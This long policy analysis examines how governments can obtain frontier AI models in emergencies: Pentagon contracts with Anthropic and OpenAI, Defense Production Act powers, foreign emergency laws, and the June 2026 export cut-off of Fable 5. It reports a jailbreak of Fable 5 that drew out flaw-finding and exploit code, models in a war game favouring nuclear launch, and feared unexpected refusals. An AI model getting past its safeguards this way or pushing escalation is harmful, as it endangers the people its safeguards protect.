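Under Anthropic's exclusions, Claude could still have combined radar reports or advised a commander, because a person would have decided whether to fire. The choice of contract matters when the model itself would select a target and launch an interceptor.

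Suppose the contract requires the military to **ask for permission at the time**. An officer has to reach someone at the company with authority to agree, explain the situation over a secure line, wait for an answer and pass it to the crew. If each step took two minutes, the call would take eight minutes, more than a quarter of the intercontinental missile's flight and over five times Michael's 90 seconds. The company's agreement would waive only the contract term. If the model had been trained to refuse, the company would have to supply a different version, which takes far longer than any missile flight.

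An officer with a working copy of Claude would probably use it and argue about the contract later. Anthropic could not see or stop this, nor could it see or stop an officer who wanted to misuse the model. The requirement to call therefore protects against misuse only if users are honest enough to call.

With **exceptions agreed beforehand**, nobody needs to call, because the parties have already settled the wording, tested the system, removed any trained refusals that would interfere and installed the model where it will keep working during an attack. The main risk is that the military interprets the exception too broadly. Michael told Amodei that there was "no distinction in our world between weapons that are defensive or offensive". His point was reasonable, since an army can describe destroying an enemy launcher as defence.

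An exception defined by its targets would be harder to stretch. It could allow automatic fire only at incoming missiles and drones with nobody on board. That would cover the hypersonic missile and another of Michael's examples, a laser that shoots down drones above a base full of sleeping soldiers. The military would still have to ask for permission in cases the exception didn't cover, such as a bomber with a crew or a kind of attack that nobody had thought of.

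Under an **all lawful uses** contract, the military doesn't have to call the developer or consult a list of permitted uses. It still has to follow its own rules on testing and human approval, and legal permission does not help a model tell a warhead from a decoy. The contract also covers far more than missile defense, including the analysis of purchased data about Americans and, where law and department policy allow it, autonomous weapons aimed at people.

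| Contract | Steps with the developer during the attack | Fits 30 minutes? | Fits 90 seconds? | Misuse left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask at the time | Reach someone, explain, wait, pass on the answer | Perhaps | No | Users can skip the call without the developer knowing |
| Exceptions agreed beforehand | None, if the exception covers the attack | Yes | Yes | Users can stretch the meaning of "defence" |
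| All lawful uses | None | Yes | Yes | Anything that the law permits |

If the parties have foreseen an attack, exceptions agreed beforehand allow as fast a response as an "all lawful uses" contract and leave less room for misuse. Michael's objection is a real one, but it applies only to attacks they have not foreseen, and a missile heading for the United States is about the easiest emergency to foresee.

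None of the three contracts deals with bad advice from an AI model. In a war game at King's College London, versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all quickly favoured launching nuclear warheads. The Pentagon told reporters that a human would remain involved in every decision to use nuclear weapons, but a commander with minutes to decide whether to retaliate may have little time to question a model's recommendation.

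### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI reached its own agreement on the night of Friday 27 February. Sam Altman, its chief executive, was on the phone to Michael at 10 pm, settling the last details, according to The Decoder. Earlier that week, Altman had said that OpenAI would also refuse to let its models be used in autonomous weapons.

The contract language that OpenAI published lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", the phrase the Pentagon wanted. It bars the system from directing autonomous weapons by itself only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The government writes those rules, and if none of them requires human control over a particular weapon, this clause doesn't stop the system from directing it.

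OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published text supports this most clearly for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites by date, but it gives no date in the sentence about human control.

The original surveillance clause ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which seemed to allow monitoring with some constraints. Fortune (2026) noted that the government has often claimed it can legally buy and analyse commercial data on Americans in bulk, and that intelligence agencies may process Americans' data collected "incidentally" while watching someone else. *Anthropic’s line in the sand* (2026), from the business and human rights institute IHRB, recounts that after heavy criticism Altman admitted OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" and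 that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

OpenAI announced an amendment on 2 March. Under the new text, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The ban also covers deliberate tracking that relies on "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information", the practice Amodei had singled out. The Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. The next day, sources told Axios that the parties had not yet formally signed the new language (*OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal*, 2026).

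The amendment closed much of the gap on purchased data, but the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still allow incidental collection. The limit also applies "consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could read as permitting whatever those laws permit. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned that week, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation had "deserved more deliberation than they got".

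OpenAI argued that its agreement had more safeguards than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. OpenAI's contractual limits are looser than the ones Anthropic refused to give up, but OpenAI kept more technical control. It runs the model behind its own filters, so it would be more likely than Anthropic to notice if the Pentagon broke the rules.

In case C, the companies' own accounts imply that the Pentagon, oddly, rejected a contract that would have let Claude fire interceptors automatically and accepted one under which OpenAI's models could not. Anthropic says it offered an exception for missile defence. OpenAI lists no such exception and says its cloud-only deployment makes it impossible for the Pentagon to use its models to power autonomous weapons.

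### Claude in the Iran war

The United States was at war with Iran by early March, and its forces were still using Claude despite Trump's order. The Republic reported that Claude was built into classified systems the military used in the war, and the six-month phase-out allowed this to continue. Ma (2026) wrote in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* that AI was helping the military identify potential targets quickly.

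Public evidence does not show which tasks Claude performed, whether it suggested any target that US forces then struck, or how often it was wrong. In a July letter, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had not told Congress or the public how it used such tools, or given meaningful information about the limits in its contracts. The Intercept (2026) sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the Pentagon contract at the centre of the dispute.

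IHRB called on Anthropic to explain how the military had used Claude in Iran and what safeguards were in place. It pointed out that a system that ranks targets or interprets surveillance data is part of the process that leads to a strike, even if a person gives the order. Anthropic probably could not answer fully, because it cannot read the Pentagon's prompts. Anthropic's exclusions did not forbid this kind of work, and Amodei said he was proud of the company's support for "frontline warfighters".

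The phase-out also shows how much the Pentagon depended on Anthropic. Until early 2026, Claude was the only frontier model on its classified systems. Michael said he realised the danger of this after the Maduro raid, when he imagined "some refusal" by the model putting American forces at risk in a similar operation. He raised the problem with Hegseth and described it as a "whoa moment" for the Pentagon's leaders. He also worried that a rogue developer might "poison the model" so that it ignored instructions or gave false answers.

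An unexpected refusal was a more realistic fear than a sudden cut-off, because Claude had refused tasks for government users before. Anthropic said in *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that, to its knowledge, its two exclusions, on surveillance and autonomous weapons, had not affected "a single government mission". That is consistent with the earlier refusals, because Claude also refuses requests that involve neither.

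Michael's remedy was to have several suppliers. "I want to give them all the same exact terms because I need redundancy," he said. Redundancy protects the military if one supplier withdraws or its model fails. It doesn't require any supplier to drop its limits unless all of them exclude a use the military needs. An ally in a foreign war (case D) would find redundancy harder to arrange, because most possible suppliers are American and answer to the same government.

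### Eight suppliers and a draft clause

The Pentagon soon had alternatives to Anthropic. xAI had already agreed to put its Grok model on classified systems, and a Reuters report carried by Hiru News said that Google's deal allowed "any lawful government purpose". On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, but not Anthropic. The companies would supply AI for "lawful operational use", according to the Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*. Breaking Defense (2026) explained that the agreements covered both networks that handle secret data and the most highly classified systems.

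The announcement did not mention limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons. Some of the contracts may contain such limits, as OpenAI's does, so the eight agreements for "lawful operational use" could be rather different from one another, but outsiders can't check.

Civilian agencies nearly got a similar rule. On 6 March, a week after Trump's order, the General Services Administration published its draft clause for federal AI purchases and invited comments until 3 April (Letson, Fuentes and colleagues, *GSA's Proposed AI Clause*, 2026). The draft included the licence for any lawful government purpose and the ban on refusals based on company policy, which the agency dropped in June. It also had several other provisions that would have affected emergency access.

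The clause would have overridden any conflicting usage policy. It would also have made the main contractor responsible for the model supplier's compliance, so a developer could not have avoided the terms by selling through a partner. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required contractors to make reasonable efforts to give agencies 30 days with the next major version of a model before withdrawing the old one. A disaster office preparing for a hurricane (case A) would have welcomed the 30 days, which it could have used to test its procedures before the switch.

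The draft also required AI systems to be "neutral, nonpartisan" tools, meaning politically neutral in their answers, not neutral between states. The draft allowed only American AI systems.

Another provision limited human review of government data to what was strictly necessary to run the service or respond to incidents. That would protect patients' records after a cyberattack on hospitals (case B), for instance. But a developer that isn't allowed to look at how an agency uses its model can hardly tell whether the agency is breaking any rules that remain in the contract.

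## Whether emergency powers can compel an AI developer

When Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act in February 2026, news reports did not make clear which of the act's powers he meant to use. The act plainly lets the US government put its orders ahead of those from a developer's other customers, and it probably does not let the government force a developer to build a different model. Hegseth seems to have wanted the same model without the company's limits on its use, which falls between the two. Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers that, and no court appears to have decided.

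Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in September 1950, early in the Korean War. In *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021), Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, writes that its drafters had steel and tanks in mind but concludes that it applies to AI. Three of the original seven titles remain. Title I covers orders and supplies, Title III lets the government pay companies to expand production, and Title VII includes a power to demand information. The act's power to requisition property ended in 1953, so the government could not simply seize a model's weights under the act.

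### How a Title I order works

Section 101 (*Priority in contracts and orders* in the U.S. Code) lets the president require a company to perform contracts that he considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" before any others. An agency does this by putting a priority rating and a delivery date on a purchase order. *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the company to accept the order on terms no worse than it gives comparable customers, and to postpone unrated work if it could not otherwise deliver on time. The company normally has 10 or 15 working days to answer, depending on the rating. In an emergency, the agency can demand an answer within six hours if the hazard has already occurred, or 12 hours if it is imminent.

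The president may also require any company he finds capable of the work to accept such a contract. The statute ties this power to "assuring such priority", and it is unclear whether the power extends to work the company does not normally do.

The allocation power is even broader. The president may decide who gets materials, services and facilities, and how much, "upon such conditions" as he thinks national defence requires. Congress added services in 1991, which makes it easier to apply the power to a model that a developer runs in the cloud. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, however, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without causing appreciable hardship in that market.

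Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, a company may refuse an order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the order is for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". FEMA's rules have the same two exceptions. Under the Commerce rules, a company may also refuse to supply something it makes only for its own use and has not sold for two years, which would seem to cover a model that a developer uses internally but has never released. Anyone who wilfully disobeys a valid order risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

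The word "defense" hardly narrows these powers. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) points out that the legal definition includes emergency preparedness, the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure, and military assistance to any foreign nation. All four test cases seem to fit that definition.

### From Korean War metals to COVID-19 vaccines

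During the Korean War, the government used the Defense Production Act's allocation power to ration aluminium, copper and other materials between military and civilian producers (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*). It has barely used that power since, but priority orders are routine. According to Baker, the Defense Department uses Title I more than 300,000 times a year.

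Some of the better-known uses of the act came during disasters and shortages. After Hurricane Katrina, President George W. Bush used it to repair railway tracks so that supplies could cross Mississippi (Breaking Defense, 2024). The government also used it to direct energy sales during California's power crisis of 2000 and 2001.

In March 2020 President Trump found that protective equipment and ventilators met the test for controlling the civilian market, and he let the health secretary decide how to distribute them. His administration was slow to use these powers, but in the second half of the year it used priority orders 18 times to direct raw materials to makers of vaccines and treatments. The Biden administration later used the act to help Merck make a competitor's vaccine. Baker praises this as a "friendly" use because officials and the companies worked out together what was needed.

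Biden also applied the act to AI, but through Title VII. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and the Commerce Department had mostly used it to survey industries. In October 2023 Biden ordered developers of powerful models to report on their training runs, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests. Companies had to start reporting by late January 2024. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* called this "clearly an overreach". Bullock and colleagues found the main legal objections dubious, but the order has since been rescinded and no court tested it. An agency could use the power to learn before an emergency which models exist and where they run, but not to gain the use of a model during one.

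The act can also support cooperation. In June 2026 Trump invoked its section on "voluntary agreements" to deal with bottlenecks in munitions production, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Such an agreement lets companies plan together for national defence and shields competitors from antitrust law. AI developers could voluntarily use one to decide in advance how to share work after a cyberattack on hospitals and the power grid (case B).

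### What else a court would consider

Besides the act and its regulations, a court would consider the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect Congress to speak clearly if it gives the executive a power of vast economic or political importance. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, notes that the Supreme Court recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

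A developer could also invoke the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic decisions about what to show users are protected expression. Several justices questioned how far that principle extends, and courts have not settled whether training a model counts as protected expression.

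The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an 18th-century law that lets courts issue orders to support their own work. A magistrate judge in New York refused, because the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". In California, another magistrate ordered Apple to help, which would have meant writing special software. The FBI dropped the California case after getting into the phone another way, so no higher court settled the question.

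### Being served first

The mildest demand is for priority access to the developer's ordinary service. If a hurricane (case A) overloaded that service, FEMA could place a rated order and have its requests answered before those of banks and software firms. Rozenshtein calls this authority well established. The developer already supplies the item, so it would have no ground for refusal unless FEMA rejected its standard terms. The major questions doctrine would also give the developer little help, because Congress granted this power explicitly and agencies use it every day. The developer would not have to express anything new, and it would not have to write any software, which Apple would have had to do.

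Baker suggests that the government could also claim priority for cloud computing in a crisis. That would help if the shortage were at the cloud provider rather than the developer.

US law can require a developer to serve one customer first, and those who wait may include a neighbouring country's disaster office, so the developer can't guarantee equal terms to users everywhere. It could still keep its promises not to allow certain uses, because a priority order changes only the sequence of the work.

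### New contract terms

A stronger order would make a developer accept a contract it had declined, such as one to provide engineers around the clock during hurricane season or to install its usual model on a classified network. The government would rely on its power to "require acceptance and performance" of contracts by any company able to carry them out.

Whether that is enough depends on what the developer already sells. If it gives large commercial customers the same support, it can hardly refuse. If it has never worked on a classified network, it could claim the exception for "a service not performed". The Commerce Department can override that exception, but only within the powers Congress granted it.

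FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security read the act as allowing them to force companies to accept contracts, even for products the companies do not normally make. Baker disagrees, writing that such a power "ought to be clearly stated in the law". His reading seems safer, because Congress linked the power to compel acceptance of contracts to putting defence orders first, and the major questions doctrine gives courts another reason to read an unclear power narrowly.

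The constitutional argument is still weak against this demand, because terms about support hours or server locations express very little. The Apple precedent would matter only if installing the model required substantial new engineering.

### The same model without usage limits

Hegseth's demand was probably for the existing version of Claude without Anthropic's contractual bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Both sides have respectable arguments, which depend on what counts as the product.

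The government could argue that Claude has the same weights and abilities whatever the contract permits, so the government is asking only for different terms. Anthropic could argue that its limits are part of the service and that it does not offer Claude to anyone without them, so the government is ordering an item the company does not supply. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Rozenshtein cites, thinks neither argument is "a slam dunk".

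Anthropic has a second defence under the regulation, that the Pentagon refuses to accept its regularly established terms of sale. A government lawyer would argue that these terms are too negotiable to count as established, because Anthropic has tailored its restrictions for selected government customers since 2024 and offered exceptions for missile defence and drone swarms in the talks.

The Pentagon could avoid some of these difficulties by using the allocation power, which lets the president set "conditions" that might include dropping the usage limits. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording arguably favours the government. But in the Korean War the government used allocation to divide scarce metals among producers. Removing a seller's safety terms from a contract would be a very different use, and a court could well ask for clearer authority from Congress.

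Free speech arguments and the Apple case help the developer less against an order to drop a contract term than against an order to retrain Claude. Dropping the term would not change anything Claude writes or require anyone to write new code.

Such an order might have changed little on the Pentagon's existing systems, where Anthropic could neither see nor stop what users did with Claude. It would have mattered more for the next model, which Anthropic could otherwise withhold. OpenAI's cloud arrangement is a harder case because OpenAI runs separate filters around its model. Switching them off changes the service OpenAI performs but not the model's weights.

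### A retrained model

The most forceful demand is for a model that no longer refuses requests. To meet it, Anthropic would have to train a replacement for Claude, which looks much more like making a new product than changing terms does. The regulation's exception for items a company does not supply fits this case best.

The government could still argue that the act covers retraining, because its definition of services includes the "development" of a critical technology item. Anthropic also supplies Claude Gov, so officials could say that adapting models for the government is already part of its business. Anthropic could reply that agreeing to one adaptation does not oblige it to make others. Given the major questions doctrine, I expect courts would want clearer statutory authority than a definition before letting the president force a company to redesign its product.

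The speech argument is strongest against an order to remove a model's refusals, because a developer decides through training how its model responds to moral questions. If those decisions are editorial, the order would force the company to express values it rejects. If judges regard the refusals as a safety feature, like the limiter on an engine, the argument mostly fails.

Apple's case is also a close parallel, since the company objected to building something at odds with its own product. But the government would start from a stronger position than the FBI did, because the Defense Production Act expressly allows some compulsion, whereas the All Writs Act, which the FBI relied on, only fills gaps in other laws.

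Even a valid order might not produce a good model. Title I does not apply to employment contracts, so the government could not use it to make researchers stay. Retraining is also slow, so an order of this kind would be useful in a missile attack (case C) only if the government had issued it long before.

### Why a threat can work without an order

A company that received a formal order would probably comply under protest, because defying it is a crime, and immediately ask a court to suspend it. Judges can sometimes do so within days, but they have little case law to guide them. Apart from disputes over foreign investment, Baker found surprisingly few lawsuits under the act, and most of the leading cases date from the 1950s.

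This uncertainty gives the government leverage. A developer has to consider the cost of a lawsuit, the loss of other federal business and the chance of a ruling that strengthens the government's hand against the whole industry. The government risks losing in court only if it issues the order. Baker writes that "sometimes the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage" to get a result through consultation. Rozenshtein applies this to Hegseth, arguing that he needed only a threat credible enough to change the company's behaviour.

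The threat failed against Anthropic, which refused, and the government turned to a supply-chain designation instead of issuing the order. The threat may have had more effect on other companies. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that blacklisting one company would show many more what the government was willing to do. But xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work, so its agreement is poor evidence that the threat worked.

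The government can also lose political support by making threats. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim said turning the act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

### Essential and a risk at the same time

Rozenshtein, like Amodei, found Hegseth's two threats hard to reconcile, because an order under the Defense Production Act would treat Claude as essential while a supply-chain designation would treat it as a danger.

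They are not quite contradictory. An army can depend on a supplier and fear that the supplier will let it down, and the fear grows with the dependence. A government in that position might compel deliveries for a few months while it found a replacement. The six-month phase-out that Trump allowed had much the same purpose, without a compulsory order.

The two threats still weaken each other in court. If the Pentagon had declared Claude unsafe for defence systems, Anthropic could have quoted that finding against any later claim that national defence required Claude. An order to supply Claude would likewise have undermined the designation. The government would have had to explain why it was concerned about the company's contract terms and not the model's security, which would have come close to admitting that the designation was a bargaining tool.

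### The expiry date

Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. Congress has done so at least 53 times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), but let them lapse from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. At the time of Hegseth's threat, they were due to expire on 30 September 2026.

Congress extended them to 11 December 2026 in a stopgap spending bill, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) records that Trump signed the bill on 2 September. On 5 December, Representative Joe Courtney said negotiators would probably extend the stopgap into March, according to Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*. The Defense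 Production Act has its own line in the stopgap, so Congress would have to renew that line too.

If the powers lapsed, the government could no longer place new priority orders under the general defence power or demand information under section 705. The provisions on voluntary agreements have no expiry date, so a plan that developers had agreed to could continue.

### What H.R. 7688 would change

The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 7688, proposes a longer renewal of the act, to 2031. Warren Davidson, a Republican, introduced it with members of both parties the day after Hegseth met Amodei, and the House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. Davidson later offered the text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA* reported that the House passed its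 version of that bill, including a renewal of the act to 2031, by 216 votes to 212. The House and Senate had not agreed on a final version by mid-November.

H.R. 7688 would add a condition to Title I requiring that the government be using its powers to address a national emergency declared by the president, a natural disaster declared under the Stafford Act (the main federal disaster law), or a public health emergency determined by the health secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) interprets this condition as a limit on all of Title I.

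The wording of the bill supports a narrower reading. The bill would add the condition to subsection (b), which restricts only control of "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". The powers to prioritize orders, compel companies to accept them and allocate services are in subsection (a). There the bill would only delete the words "or appropriate", so the president would have to consider an order necessary. An order to a single developer would not normally control a whole civilian market, and a hosted model is arguably a service rather than a material. On this reading, Hegseth could have made the same threat without a declared emergency even if the bill had been law.

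On the broader reading, the four cases would come out as follows.

| Case | Declaration that would fit | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A: hurricane | Natural disaster | An agency may want to place its order before landfall |
| B: cyberattack | National emergency, or public health emergency for the hospitals | A public health emergency may not cover repairs to the power grid |
| C: missile attack | National emergency | The attack is over before the six-hour minimum for an answer |
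| D: war abroad | National emergency | The president must link an ally's needs to an American emergency |

None of these difficulties would stop a determined president. Under the Stafford Act, he can declare an "emergency" before a storm arrives, although it is unclear whether that would count as a "natural disaster". He could remove the doubt by also declaring a national emergency. Dozens of national emergencies are usually in force, mostly to support sanctions, and one concerns foreign cyberattacks. The condition would probably restrain a president most in peacetime disputes over contract terms, where he would have to name an emergency and show that the order addressed it.

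Other parts of the bill would strengthen the government's position. Agencies could "waive or revise relevant regulations" to buy critical technologies faster. If frontier models count as critical technologies, an agency might waive the exception for items a company does not supply, and the developer would have to rely on the statute alone. The maximum fine would rise from $10,000 to $100,000, which is still trivial for a large AI company. The changes to Title I would not settle whether the government can remove a developer's usage limits or order it to retrain a model.

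### Emergency powers in the EU, China and Britain

The EU's AI Act relaxes rules in an emergency but does not compel anyone to supply a model. Once its requirements for high-risk systems apply, a provider will normally have to complete a conformity assessment, a check against the legal requirements, before such a system goes into use. Article 46 lets national authorities allow a system into use before the assessment is finished, for reasons such as public security or the protection of life. In urgent cases, police or civil protection agencies may start using a system first and apply for permission without undue delay. If the authority refuses, they must stop using the system and discard the results. This could help a European disaster office in case A if a developer was willing to serve it. The act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes,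 so it would not affect an army's use of AI in cases C and D.

China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian facilities, equipment and other materials when the national legislature's standing committee orders mobilisation in response to a threat to the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security. Organisations and individuals must hand them over, though the state owes compensation. This power covers requisitioning a data centre more clearly than ordering a developer to retrain a model. But Chinese companies must already cooperate with state security agencies on request, so the government would seldom need the mobilisation law to get a developer's help.

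Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 is the closest of these laws to an American emergency order. Ministers may make temporary regulations if an emergency has begun or is about to begin, the need is urgent, and existing law may not be enough. The regulations can requisition property, with or without compensation, and can require people or organisations to perform particular functions. They last at most 30 days, and lapse sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven days of receiving them. Britain did not use these powers even during COVID-19.

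For frontier AI, the main limit on the British law is geographical. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American, as are Anthropic and OpenAI. British ministers could requisition a data centre in Britain, but they would have few ways to make a company in California keep its model running in that data centre, especially if the US government had ordered it to stop.

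## Cyber emergencies and the cut-off of foreign users, April to July 2026

For 18 days in June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export law to bar foreign nationals, including those in allied countries, from Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic considered one of them better than any other model at finding flaws in software. In February, the Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to get Claude on its own terms.

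### Why it matters who gets the model first

Almost every large program contains flaws that nobody has noticed. Someone who finds one can report it to the software's maker for repair or use it to break in, and the search is the same either way. Security specialists call a flaw a zero-day if the software's maker does not yet know about it. With a better flaw-finding model, defenders can repair software before attackers know where to look, unless attackers get the model first and break in before a repair exists. Hospitals stay exposed longer than most organizations because they can't restart every scanner and monitor whenever a repair arrives.

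Anthropic's Mythos made government access to frontier AI in emergencies an urgent question in April 2026. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) report that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found the model could carry out, with some reliability, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people about 20 hours. OpenAI soon had a model with similar abilities. Ball and Frazier argue that developers learn what their models can do weeks or months before the institutions that have to defend against them, and that small businesses and local governments are the least able to catch up.

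Keeping the newest models, such as Mythos, from attackers removes only some of the danger. RUSI points out that tools and skilled operators also matter a great deal, and that many organisations still neglect basics such as secure logins and resistance to phishing. Anthropic says a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets in late 2025. Restricting Mythos still gives defenders time to find the flaws that weaker models miss.

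### Project Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber

Anthropic did not release the April model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Under Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 11 launch partners for defensive work: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

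The main criterion was how many other people depend on an organisation's software. This makes sense, because a repair to Windows or Linux can protect a hospital in Lisbon that has never used Mythos. However, it would not fix a badly configured server inside that hospital. All 11 launch partners are also based in the United States. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations. RUSI dates this expansion to 2 June and sees it partly as an attempt to make amends with European organisations.

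Two governments had early access to Mythos. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American electronic spying and protects military networks, was using the model although the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic. The NSA's British counterparts said they had access through the AI Security Institute. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that by August the NSA was using versions of Mythos to test the defences of US military networks, and was evaluating whether the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Glasswing partners could use the model only for defence, so Anthropic was allowing its own government wider use than anyone else.

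OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme gives security researchers, experts and companies access to versions of its models for this kind of work. OpenAI vets the researchers and expects them to use the models defensively, according to WinBuzzer's *New Trump AI Executive Order Seeks Early Frontier Model Access* (2026). Some security researchers have complained that they do not understand what type of access they have or how far they may test a model.

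In both schemes, the company decides who counts as a defender. That is probably unavoidable at first, because somebody has to choose quickly and the developer knows the model best. But a hospital that a developer turned down would have no obvious way to appeal. RUSI asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what those denied access can do about it.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June President Trump signed an order that gave the US government a role in these choices. Under an earlier draft, the government would have asked developers for access to new models for up to 90 days before wider release. Tom's Hardware reports that the signed version cut this to 30 days. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the following process.

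Federal agencies had 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

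A developer can decline to hand over its model, but it cannot decline the classification. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, wrote on X that the NSA decides the classification "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". Breaking Defense, which quoted him, added that the government does not have to tell developers the results.

The 30-day preview could help defenders if agencies use it to find flaws and pass them on. The order also created a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing fixes, and it called for officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it has a reason to keep some of the flaws to itself. The order mentions limits on how the government may use a model during the preview,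 but leaves officials to set them. It has no provision for hospitals or governments in allied countries.

### The letters of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. Some later accounts confuse the names. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026), for example, calls the April model Mythos 5.

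Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company it needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026).

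Two law firms, HSF Kramer and Spencer Fane (*When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, 2026), say that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the order. Anthropic's statements don't include this figure, but the company later wrote that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone and left its other models running. Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5.

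Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the most detailed explanation of the government's concern. According to the company, officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had "jailbroken" Fable 5, meaning they had worded their requests to get past its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

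Anthropic stood to gain from that result, but others supported it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre, CAISI, judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If Kimi could do the same work, barring Canadians from Fable 5 did little to keep the technique from China. Officials may have feared that a more serious jailbreak would follow, and Anthropic expects someone to eventually find one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. That fear would be a better reason for the order, but it would apply to every developer's models.

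On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners, US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5 again. The letter allowing this, which Reddie (2026) quotes, also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

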